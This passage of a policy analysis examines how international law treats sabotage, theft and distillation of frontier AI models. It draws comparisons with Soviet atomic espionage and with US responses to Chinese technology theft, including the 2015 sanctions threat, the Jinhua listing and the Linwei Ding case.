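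A frontier training cluster is a difficult case even under the wider definition. Ireland's example concerns critical infrastructure and Italy's concerns essential services. A cluster that serves hospitals and banks might count as either, but one that only trains the next model provides no service whose loss the public would notice immediately. France considers the target and the attacker's intentions, which could help the victim more, particularly if the model was meant for the armed forces.

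Article 2(4) also prohibits threats of force. Japan describes a threat of force as one state indicating that it will use force unless another accepts its demands. A warning that missile strikes will follow unless a rival stops a training run closely matches that description. Finland would extend the rule to a sufficiently precise threat of a cyberattack as grave as a use of force. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed standoff, rivals would deter one another by threatening sabotage. Those threats are therefore legally doubtful even if no one carries them out, at least where the sabotage would itself amount to unlawful force.

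### Armed attack and self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The judges in *Nicaragua* reserved that term for the gravest uses of force. A state can therefore suffer an illegal use of force without gaining a right to respond with force, and most lawyers think it may then take only non-forcible countermeasures. The United States, however, has long claimed that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defence. It is therefore more likely than most other governments to consider a forcible response to minor destructive sabotage lawful.

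Stuxnet, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, shows how unsettled the threshold is. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet amounted to an armed attack. Many commentators call it a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has officially done so.

Self-defence also has to be necessary and proportionate, which means that force must be needed to stop or repel the attack and must go no further than that purpose requires. The International Court of Justice held that American action against Nicaragua failed both tests. It was unnecessary because it began months after El Salvador, which the United States claimed to be defending, had repulsed the rebels' main offensive. It was disproportionate because mining ports and attacking oil installations went far beyond what the help Nicaragua was said to have given those rebels could justify.

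These limits make it hard to enforce a red line lawfully by force. Deterrence by punishment requires a state to hit back after the harm is done, so that nobody tries it again. International law forbids this as an armed reprisal. A government that identified its saboteur six months later would have to show that more attacks were coming to justify using force. Force would be even harder to justify after a theft of model weights, because copying a file isn't an armed attack, however valuable the file.

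Other states may help defend the victim if it declares that it has suffered an armed attack and asks for help. If a missile hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the Emirates would normally be the state under attack. The United States would then need a request from the Emirates before helping to defend it, unless it could show that it had itself been attacked.

### Striking before the rival has finished

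States have argued about defence against future attacks since 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." Many lawyers accept this as the test for whether an attack is imminent enough to justify self-defence. Others read Article 51 as allowing self-defence only once an attack has begun. The judges in *Nicaragua* expressly declined to decide the question.

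Most of the Tallinn experts loosened Webster's test. They would let a state act when it has its last chance to defend itself effectively, even if the attack is not about to begin. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence might argue that this chance ends when the training run does, because no defence would work afterwards.

But the experts' version still requires an adversary that has the means to attack and has decided to do so. A training run doesn't establish either, because the finished system might not work as feared and its owner might use it only for commercial software. Corn and Jensen consider China's AI development "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack. The argument would be stronger if the rival had announced that it would use the system to disable other countries' nuclear forces and was close to being able to do so, but very few cases are likely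 to be that clear.

Most lawyers reject preventive attack because it would let any state bomb a neighbour over a threat it only predicts. China could use the same doctrine to justify attacking American data centres. Governments have generally rejected the doctrine too. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. In 2002, the Bush administration argued that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction called for a broader definition of an imminent threat. Two years later, a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN secretary-general responded that a state with good evidence of a distant threat should take that evidence to the Security Council. The United States and China can each veto any resolution there, so the Council won't authorise an attack on either country's AI projects.

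Milder preventive measures have only slightly more support. Austria rejects planting destructive code in another state's networks before that state has breached international law, because a countermeasure must respond to a breach. States sometimes plead necessity to excuse an illegal act, but they must show a grave and imminent peril, and the plea can't excuse a use of force.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

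Once a war has begun, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, regardless of who started the war or whether they had a right to. A state that is lawfully defending itself can therefore still break the law by attacking an unlawful target.

A data centre is a lawful target, or military objective, if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to buildings like those Iran hit in 2026. A data centre that stores military intelligence or runs a model that helps plan operations would qualify. A contract between the armed forces and the data centre's owner would not be enough, because the building itself must serve the military or be intended to. An attacker in doubt must presume that the building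 is civilian.

A data centre that trained a military model last year isn't a lawful target on that ground alone, since destroying it now wouldn't affect the model already in use. A data centre that is updating the model, or that the armed forces plan to use, could be a lawful target. A cluster training a commercial model that soldiers might someday find useful is a much more doubtful target. The United States defines military targets more broadly than most of its allies do, and includes some economic assets that sustain an enemy's war effort. This might cover a commercial AI industry that paid for a large part of that effort.

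Many data centres serve soldiers and civilians at once. *Clouds of war*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, accepts that such a building may be a legitimate target. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer, told The Intercept (2026) that on the dominant view, military use can turn the whole building into a military objective. He added that a military may raise legal concerns of its own by putting its systems on a commercial cloud, if doing so makes a strike on civilian services more likely.

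The attacker must still avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. When weighing this harm, the United States and Israel do not count damage to civilian servers inside a building that is itself a military objective, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross would. On either view, foreseeable deaths from a hospital losing its computers would count, but people's inability to order food would not. If the military's data is also stored elsewhere, destroying one site gains the attacker less and so justifies less civilian harm.

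### Five cases

The table assumes peacetime and clear proof that a state was responsible. The narrow reading favours the accused state, and the broad reading favours the victim.

| Act | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation through false accounts | Lawful, though unfriendly | Unauthorised access, so a breach of sovereignty | Sanctions; countermeasures only on the broad reading |
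| Weight theft by intrusion | Espionage, not unlawful in itself | Breach of sovereignty from the moment of entry | Sanctions; countermeasures only on the broad reading |
| Silent corruption of a run | No breach until the victim can show a loss of function | Breach of sovereignty on entry, and intervention if meant to control AI policy | Sanctions; countermeasures once there is a breach |
| Destruction of servers by malware | Force if hardware is wrecked, otherwise a breach of sovereignty | Force even if the servers are only disabled, and an armed attack if grave enough | Countermeasures; self-defence only against an armed attack |
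| Missile strike on a data centre | Force, but perhaps too minor for an armed attack if damage is slight | Armed attack | Self-defence if necessary and proportionate; otherwise countermeasures |

Distillation is the least certain case, because states wrote their positions with break-ins in mind. A customer who uses a false name tricks the company into providing a service, and it is unclear whether that counts as penetrating the company's systems.

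Several smaller acts might also together amount to an armed attack even if none would alone. Austria accepts this for cyber operations. A state that wrecked one cluster's cooling system might face only countermeasures, but if it did the same to ten clusters over a few months, the victim could plausibly claim a right to use force to prevent further sabotage.

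## How did states respond to Soviet theft of atomic secrets?

Spies inside the American atomic bomb project gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists tested a copy in August 1949. In response, the United States and Britain jailed spies and tightened secrecy, and the United States built a far more powerful bomb. Neither country attacked the Soviet Union. The theft gave them no legal right to use force, but the officials who rejected war in those years mostly did so for other reasons.

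### What the spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a communist physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for Britain, joined the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1944 as part of the British team. He gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the implosion bomb, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. He also explained that plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which makes simpler designs fail. *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), with the historian, notes that Soviet scientists had not known about the spontaneous splitting, as they had no plutonium to experiment on.

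Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist at Los Alamos, independently passed on the implosion design. Haynes and Klehr's *Venona* names a third source there, the technician David Greenglass, who supplied part of the bomb's trigger mechanism. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, had recruited him. Rosenberg's network was mostly engineers, and its most valuable material probably concerned radar, other military electronics and aircraft rather than the bomb.

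The Soviet leadership distrusted its own spies, so it helped to have two descriptions of the same design. In October 1941, a British agent had sent Moscow a secret report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap.

### How Venona exposed them

Both governments knew about some of the spying by late 1945. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected that September and exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given the Soviets samples of uranium. But the more damaging spies remained hidden until American codebreakers began to read Soviet telegrams in a project later called Venona.

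The telegrams used one-time pads, lists of random numbers that the sender adds to a coded message and the receiver subtracts. This cipher is unbreakable if the sender uses each page only once, but Soviet pads contained duplicate pages. If two messages *a* and *b* use the same random numbers *k*, subtracting one telegram from the other gives

(*a* + *k*) − (*b* + *k*) = *a* − *b*.

The random numbers cancel out, and a patient analyst can sometimes work out both messages from what is left.

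According to the National Security Agency's *Venona Story* (2019), American codebreakers began working on Soviet telegrams in February 1943. In December 1946, they read part of a 1944 telegram that listed leading scientists on the bomb project. Army intelligence told the FBI about the Venona project in the late summer of 1947, and British codebreakers had joined by 1948. Investigators identified Fuchs in the summer of 1949, around the time of the first Soviet atomic test, and the Rosenbergs in 1950. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and identified his courier. The courier led the FBI to Greenglass, who implicated Julius Rosenberg.

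Hall never confessed. The US government had little evidence against him besides Venona, which it considered too valuable to reveal in court, so it never prosecuted him. OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*, a US Energy Department history, reports that Kim Philby, a Soviet agent in British intelligence, told Moscow about Venona in 1949. The US government did not publicly confirm that Venona existed until 1995.

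The role of Oscar Seborer, another Soviet source at Los Alamos, stayed hidden even longer, for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019).

### How much time did the theft save?

Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies that spying saved it two or three years. Carnegie Corporation (1995) gives his view more loosely as "months or even years." It also quotes Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, who wrote that espionage let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. Michael Gordin is more sceptical in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009). He points out that Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything the spies sent, so they may have saved little time, though they avoided a great deal of uncertainty.

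The estimates vary partly because it is hard to tell whether the design or the fissile material was holding the project back. A bomb requires both, and scientists can work on them at the same time, so it is ready when the slower one is finished. Suppose the material takes four years, while the design takes five years without spies and two with them. The theft saves three years of design work but brings the bomb forward by only one year, because the material still takes four.

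The Soviets had severe trouble getting uranium, and Holloway says that in August 1945 they didn't know where it would come from. By 1951 their atomic project involved more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of whom were mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The Soviets also found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov reportedly thought had saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. If the lower estimates of how much the spying helped are right, this find may have helped almost as much.

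However, the spies also sent information about reactors and uranium separation, which helped the Soviets produce fissile material. The implosion design also let them use plutonium when they had no highly enriched uranium, which they did not produce until 1951, according to Holloway. Without the stolen design, they might have waited for the uranium and built a simpler bomb with it, which would fit his estimate of 1951 or 1952.

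People also disagree about whether those years mattered. When Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced the Rosenbergs in 1951, he blamed them for the Korean War. Some historians agree that having the bomb made Stalin bolder. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, thinks the communist victory in China influenced Stalin more, since the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for only three bombs by the end of 1949.

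### Trials, secrecy and a bigger bomb

| Date | Response | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 1946 | The US Atomic Energy Act restricts atomic information and ends sharing with Britain | Control of atomic energy after the war; the Nunn May case strengthened support for secrecy |
| March 1947 | Truman orders loyalty checks on federal employees | Fear of communists in government |
| November 1949 | The United States and its allies set up CoCom to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc | The wider Cold War |
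| January 1950 | Truman decides to develop the hydrogen bomb | The Soviet atomic test |
| March 1950 | A British court sentences Fuchs to 14 years | The theft |
| June 1953 | The United States executes Julius and Ethel Rosenberg | The theft |

Only the trials were a direct response to the theft, and the sentences varied in severity. Fuchs, who had given away far more than the Rosenbergs, served about nine years, and the maximum sentence for passing secrets to a country that had been an ally at the time was fourteen. The case against Ethel Rosenberg was weak, and her brother, Greenglass, admitted decades later that he had given false evidence against her.

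The Atomic Energy Act hurt Britain more than the Soviet Union. Britain had put its own bomb project aside to help the Americans, and wartime agreements had promised further cooperation. After the Act, Britain had to finish a bomb by itself, and tested it in 1952. Fuchs's exposure made Washington more reluctant to resume sharing, and full cooperation on weapons didn't return until 1958. The Act also came too late to protect what Fuchs already knew. He attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946, returned to Britain that summer, and passed what he had learned to Moscow in 1948.

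Both countries also tightened their security clearances. The 1946 Act required FBI background checks for people with access to restricted atomic data. In the early 1950s, Britain introduced "positive vetting", in which investigators looked into the lives of people in sensitive posts instead of only checking their names against files.

CoCom restricted sales of weapons, nuclear equipment and other advanced goods until 1994. The Soviet Union would have faced these controls even if Fuchs had never contacted a Soviet agent, so the controls did little to discourage future spying. They may even have encouraged it, because stealing restricted technology became more valuable once the Soviets couldn't buy it.

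Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb was a reaction to the Soviet test. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Fuchs's confession came too late to affect it. The bomb's supporters still argued for hurrying because Fuchs's information might have given the Soviets a head start. The physicist Hans Bethe replied in 1952 that the early American ideas had been wrong on every important point, so anyone who followed them would fail. Russian records later showed that Soviet scientists had pursued one of those designs without success until 1954.

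The American decision to develop a hydrogen bomb helped speed up the Soviet project. Beria had received a recommendation in 1949 to develop one but did not act on it until Truman's announcement. According to an Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, he then demanded draft decrees, which Stalin signed before the end of February 1950. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb in 1953 and a full one in 1955.

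### The case for preventive war, and why it lost

Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb, and some people wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared. They argued that war with the Soviet Union was likely anyway and would be far worse once both sides had atomic weapons. Gentile finds that this idea was widespread among American military planners after the war, although leaders were often cryptic about it because it conflicted with the American ideal of never striking first. Bertrand Russell publicly proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, which he thought it would probably do.

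The argument for preventive war became more urgent after the Soviet atomic test. In April 1950, the National Security Council relayed an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by the middle of that year and 200 by mid-1954. On 25 August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called on Americans to become "aggressors for peace." Pace writes in *What Are We Waiting For* that Matthews compared this to the American Revolution, when patriots had started a war for freedom. The State Department disowned the speech. The Air Force suspended a general, Orvil Anderson, after a newspaper quoted him as saying he was ready to destroy the Soviet bomb sites. Truman said in a national broadcast that the United States didn't believe in preventive war.

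The government's reasons appear in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the April 1950 policy paper that contained the estimate. It took the case for war seriously, including the argument that the West would never mobilise fully without one, but gave several grounds for rejecting it:

- Atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and Soviet forces could still occupy most of Europe and Asia.
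- The long war that followed would destroy much of Western Europe.
- Responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and many people, especially in Europe, would doubt that the war was just.
- Even victory would leave the United States struggling to build a stable international order.

The paper left room for pre-emption, because it would allow an attack on Soviet forces if a Soviet blow was already on its way.

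The military objection to starting a war was well founded. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country. Two years earlier, in mid-1947, the United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs. *Historical Trends on Preemption* considers moral aversion to starting a war probably the most important reason for American restraint. This is difficult to establish, because the moral and military objections both favored restraint. The moral objection would have been much harder to sustain if the generals had been able to promise a quick victory.

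A smaller attack, on the bomb project alone, would have required knowing where the project was, and the United States knew very little about that. According to a CIA history, the first US estimate of when the Soviets might have a bomb, made in October 1946, rested on almost no evidence. Without a new system for detecting distant explosions, the United States might have missed the 1949 Soviet test.

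The theft played little part in this debate. Advocates of war wanted to prevent or destroy a Soviet arsenal regardless of how the Soviets had obtained it. By the time investigators identified Fuchs, the Soviet Union either had a bomb or was about to test one, and force could no longer undo his disclosures.

### Two later thefts

In 1981, Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell, began giving French intelligence thousands of documents on Soviet theft of Western technology. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov, and the documents showed American officials what the KGB was trying to obtain. Gus Weiss, who worked on the case at the National Security Council, later wrote that the CIA had arranged for the Soviets to acquire doctored goods, including computer chips, turbines for a gas pipeline and plans for chemical plants. Western governments also expelled Soviet officers,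 including 47 from France in April 1983.

Thomas Reed, another former National Security Council official, claimed in a 2004 memoir that doctored control software had caused a huge explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. Little evidence supports the story, though it is popular in writing about cyberattacks. Weiss's account mentions flawed turbines but no explosion, and a retired KGB officer from the region said the only explosion he knew of that year was minor and had an ordinary cause. Nobody has published documents confirming Reed's version.

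The other case involved a friendly country. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for a Dutch firm that supplied Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German uranium enrichment company. He copied centrifuge designs and supplier lists, then returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he hadn't properly received the summons. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that it could watch him.

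The United States was able to punish Pakistan for its enrichment programme, and cut aid in 1979. It restored the aid after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, when Pakistan's help mattered more to it than stopping the programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### How well does the comparison fit stolen weights?

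The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how experts and officials often compare superintelligence to the atomic bomb, including the brief American monopoly on it. RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* warns against simple versions of the comparison. It rejects the idea that nuclear technology, unlike AI, came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments had to negotiate the nuclear lines over many years, and most crises were about where those lines lay. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a red line for AI, but agreeing on one may take a long time.

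The biggest difference between stealing atomic secrets and stealing model weights is how soon the thief benefits. The Soviets had the implosion design by 1945 but needed four years and an enormous industry to turn it into a bomb. A state with enough chips could run a stolen model within days. Stolen algorithmic secrets are closer to what Fuchs provided, because the thief still has to train a model. They would help a country short of chips much as the plutonium implosion design helped the Soviets, who were short of enriched uranium.

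Model weights are also easier to check than a bomb design. Soviet scientists spent years confirming what spies had told them, while a thief can run a model and see how well it performs. But tests can miss hidden behavior, so a developer could leave a doctored model for thieves to find, as the CIA reportedly did with turbines and chips.

A bomb design keeps its value much longer than an AI model does. A bomb built to the 1945 design would still destroy a city today. Investigators took about four years to identify Fuchs after he gave away the implosion design, and a stolen model would probably be obsolete after that long.

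Thieves of model weights may also be harder to prosecute than the atomic spies were. Fuchs and the Rosenbergs lived in countries that could try them, and their trials were the main direct penalty for the theft. An employee who copied a model's weights could also be tried, but a hacker working from a rival's capital almost certainly would not be. The victim would then have to punish the rival state or leave the theft unpunished.

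The reasons for rejecting war in 1950 don't all apply to sabotaging an AI project. American leaders expected an attack to start a world war, and they didn't know where the Soviet bomb plants were. Large data centres are much easier to find, and a state could damage one with malware without killing anyone. A government might therefore consider such an attack even if it would never have considered bombing the Soviet Union.

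## How has the United States answered Chinese technology espionage?

Many of the people accused of stealing American technology for China work in China, where courts can't reach them as they reached the atomic spies, so the United States has had to find other penalties. Since 2014 it has charged Chinese officers who will probably never stand trial, threatened sanctions, imposed tariffs and cut a chipmaker off from its suppliers. In October 2026 it sanctioned Chinese companies over stolen AI secrets for the first time.

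### Charging five officers

On 19 May 2014, the Justice Department unsealed charges against five officers of Unit 61398, a Chinese army hacking unit in Shanghai. These were the first criminal charges for hacking that the United States had brought against people it identified as working for a foreign state. The indictment contained 31 counts and named six victims, including the reactor builder Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and the American arm of the solar company SolarWorld.

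The officers allegedly stole technology as well as business and legal information. Prosecutors said one officer stole Westinghouse's designs for pipes and pipe supports in 2010, while the company was building reactors in China with a state-owned partner. They also said the officers took SolarWorld's production cost data and its lawyers' advice in a trade case against Chinese competitors.

China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. None of the five has stood trial. But the case showed that American investigators could trace a break-in to named individuals, which should make a later threat more believable. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division at the time, has argued that the charges helped persuade China to negotiate in 2015. The lawyers Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams concluded in a 2018 *Lawfare* essay that the strategy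 had failed. They worried that charging people Washington could not bring to trial would show how little else it was willing to do.

### The sanctions threat of 2015

President Obama signed Executive Order 13694 on 1 April 2015. It let the Treasury freeze the American assets of foreign hackers and of companies that knowingly used trade secrets stolen by hacking. The power over companies mattered more for commercial theft, because a Chinese exporter may have a great deal to lose, while an army officer in Shanghai probably has no American bank account.

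At the end of August, the *Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. President Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit in late September, and sanctions just before it would have embarrassed him. China sent its top domestic security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for talks. On 25 September, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage, and the administration did not go on to impose the sanctions.

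The threat had most of what a usable red line needs. It concerned an act that China could recognise and stop, and the penalty would hurt companies that weren't already under it. The summit set a deadline, and China could agree without admitting past wrongdoing.

But the promise covered only theft for commercial advantage, so both governments remained free to spy for military and political purposes. That same summer, the US government disclosed that hackers had taken personnel records on about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Officials suspected China. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said American agencies would have done the same given the chance, and the United States imposed no sanctions over the breach.

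The 2015 promise allows a state to steal a frontier model's weights for its intelligence service, but not for its companies. A state could steal the weights for intelligence and later pass the copy to its companies, and the victim would find it hard to show which purpose came first.

### Did the hacking fall?

In June 2016, the security company FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, a study of 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. The number of break-ins active in a given month fell from more than 60 in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, mainly on its customers' networks, so it could not distinguish groups that had stopped from those that had learned to hide better.

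The decline started around the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the sanctions threat can't explain all of it. FireEye pointed to other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which was bringing their hacking units under closer control and would have curbed officers who stole secrets on the side for money. It also cited the detailed accounts of Chinese operations that security companies had published. The indictment of May 2014 fits the timing too, but so do the military reforms.

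Some hacking of companies continued. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the day after it.

American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. In December 2018, the Justice Department charged two men who allegedly worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors said the pair belonged to a group that had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach the clients' data. By their account, the campaign began in 2014 and continued after the 2015 agreement. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the conduct violated China's commitment.

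### Two readings of 2015

On the more hopeful reading, a believable threat of sanctions led China to make a public promise within four weeks, after it had previously only denied the accusations. Detected break-ins were low for some time afterwards. China then signed similar agreements with other countries, which it had little reason to do if it thought the promise was worthless.

The sceptical reading is that China changed its methods and kept stealing. The army's hackers had been numerous and fairly careless, and the Ministry of State Security, which took over much of the work, was harder to catch. Breaking into one service provider can open dozens of clients' networks, so China could carry out fewer break-ins and still steal as many secrets.

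Both readings could be partly true, because a state may respond to a threat by giving up the thefts most likely to be noticed. Telling them apart would require data on how much stolen material reached Chinese companies before and after September 2015, which nobody has published. The timing of the relapse slightly favours the hopeful reading. American complaints grew louder in 2017 and 2018, as Washington prepared penalties that China would face regardless of what its hackers did, which would have weakened the threat. But the reorganised hacking units would also have been settling in around then.

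The evidence suggests that threats of sanctions can obtain a promise and probably suppress the crudest theft for a year or two, but none of it suggests that they can stop a state from taking something it badly wants.

Washington's position also shifted. In January 2025 the Treasury used the 2015 order to sanction a Sichuan security company over Salt Typhoon, a spying campaign against American phone and internet companies, and a hacker linked to a breach of the Treasury. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* describes these sanctions as part of a series of measures. According to Hoy's *EE.UU sanciona a ciberactores vinculados a China*, which carries the State Department's statement, the hacker was affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. Both cases were closer to the spying that Clapper had shrugged off ten years earlier than to commercial theft.

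### Tariffs

The Trump administration opened an investigation of China's technology practices in August 2017 under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government penalise unfair trade. Its March 2018 report covered pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology, state-backed purchases of American firms, and hacking. Officials put the harm at $50 billion a year or more.

In July and August 2018, the United States imposed 25 percent tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese goods. In September it added a 10 percent tariff on another $200 billion, which it raised to 25 percent the following May. China responded with its own tariffs. In the January 2020 trade agreement, China promised to strengthen its trade-secret law but promised nothing about hacking by its own agencies. Under the agreement, victims would no longer have to show actual losses before the police would investigate.

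Most of the tariffs stayed in place after the agreement. When the US Trade Representative reviewed them in May 2024, it found that China was still trying to acquire foreign technology, including by cyber theft, and had in some cases become more aggressive.

The tariffs were a poorly aimed penalty for theft. They hit Chinese furniture makers that had stolen nothing, and the economists Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found in 2019 that American buyers had borne nearly all the cost. The tariffs were also tied to so many complaints that China couldn't have gotten them lifted just by ending its hacking. They may have given Washington bargaining power on other matters, but they are weak evidence of what a penalty aimed only at theft would do.

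### The case that stopped a factory

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, was building a memory-chip factory costing more than $5 billion. It had hired UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop the technology. In 2015 and 2016, engineers left the Taiwanese branch of Micron, an American memory maker, for UMC and took confidential Micron files with them.

The Commerce Department announced on 29 October 2018 that it was adding Jinhua to the Entity List, saying the factory threatened American suppliers of chips for military systems. Three days later, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Jinhua, UMC and three individuals and valued the stolen secrets at up to $8.75 billion. American equipment makers pulled their engineers out of the factory and UMC suspended its work, which left Jinhua unable to begin mass production as planned.

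Putting Jinhua on the Entity List hurt its target faster than any other American response to technology theft has. It worked because Jinhua couldn't make chips without American machines. But other Chinese memory makers kept growing, so the listing held back Jinhua more than the industry.

UMC pleaded guilty to one trade-secret charge in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, less than 1 percent of the figure in the indictment. A federal judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024 after a trial without a jury, finding that prosecutors hadn't proved their case. By then Jinhua had been on the Entity List for more than five years.

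An official can add a company to the list without proving anything in court, so the government could act after a weight theft while the stolen model was still valuable. But without a trial, it could also punish the wrong company and leave the mistake uncorrected for years.

### The China Initiative

On the day prosecutors announced the Jinhua charges, Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme to prioritise cases of Chinese economic espionage. Its one striking success was the case against Xu Yanjun, a Ministry of State Security officer. Belgium had arrested him in April 2018, which was possible only because he had travelled to Europe to meet a source, and extradited him that October. An American jury convicted him of trying to steal aircraft-engine technology, and in November 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years.

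Many of the other cases had little to do with spying. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of them in December 2021 and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law against stealing trade secrets. A growing number accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or affiliations. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors dropped several cases, including the one against Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor Gang Chen in January 2022.

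The department ended the programme the next month. Matthew Olsen, who then ran its national security division, said he had found no evidence of biased prosecutions but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. Prosecutors continued to bring individual cases. The episode is a warning for AI developers, which employ many researchers born in China, because broad suspicion can drive some of them to take what they know to a rival.

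### A sanctions law that sat unused

Congress tried to make sanctions for stolen trade secrets automatic. The U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which took effect on 5 January 2023, requires the president to report every year on foreigners who knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. For each company named, the president must impose at least five of twelve penalties, including asset freezes, placement on the Entity List, and bans on investment and banking. The president can waive the penalties in the national interest but must explain the waiver to Congress.

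Several of the Act's provisions would suit weight theft well. It covers companies that benefit from a theft they didn't carry out, so Washington could sanction the operator of a stolen model even if a spy agency stole the weights. The Act treats a company as acting "knowingly" if it should have known. It also covers those who finance a theft, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved. But like trade-secret law generally, it fits distillation poorly, and it expires in January 2030.

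The law requires sanctions only after the president names somebody, and for three years no president did. In October 2024, Morgan Lewis' *Are US Intellectual Property–Based Sanctions Imminent?* noted that the law was still unused. The first sanctions came on 24 February 2026, and the target was Russian. According to The National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, the State Department designated Operation Zero, a broker of hacking tools, along with its owner and a related company in the United Arab Emirates. Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, had allegedly sold the broker tools that were meant to be sold only to the United States and its allies.

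The Act's history also suggests that the choice between optional and mandatory sanctions, which Just Security considers important in the distillation bill, matters less than it seems. A president can avoid imposing mandatory sanctions by not naming anyone.

### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding came to the United States from China in 2010 and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Over about a year starting in May 2022, he copied confidential files on Google's AI computing systems to a personal account. The files described Google's own chips, the network hardware that links them, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train large models. He took no model weights, but these algorithmic secrets and infrastructure designs would help someone build the machines that produce them.

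While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. In 2023 he founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of its documents as saying "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. He also had an intern swipe his identity card at Google while he was in China promoting the company.

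The FBI arrested Ding, a former Google engineer, in March 2024. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that the theft would benefit China's government. Ding had applied to a Shanghai government talent programme, but only at the end of 2023, months after the copying that the charges covered.

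Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in total, while Ding asked for home confinement (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day and two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The prison term was about twice the top of the recommended range of zero to six months.

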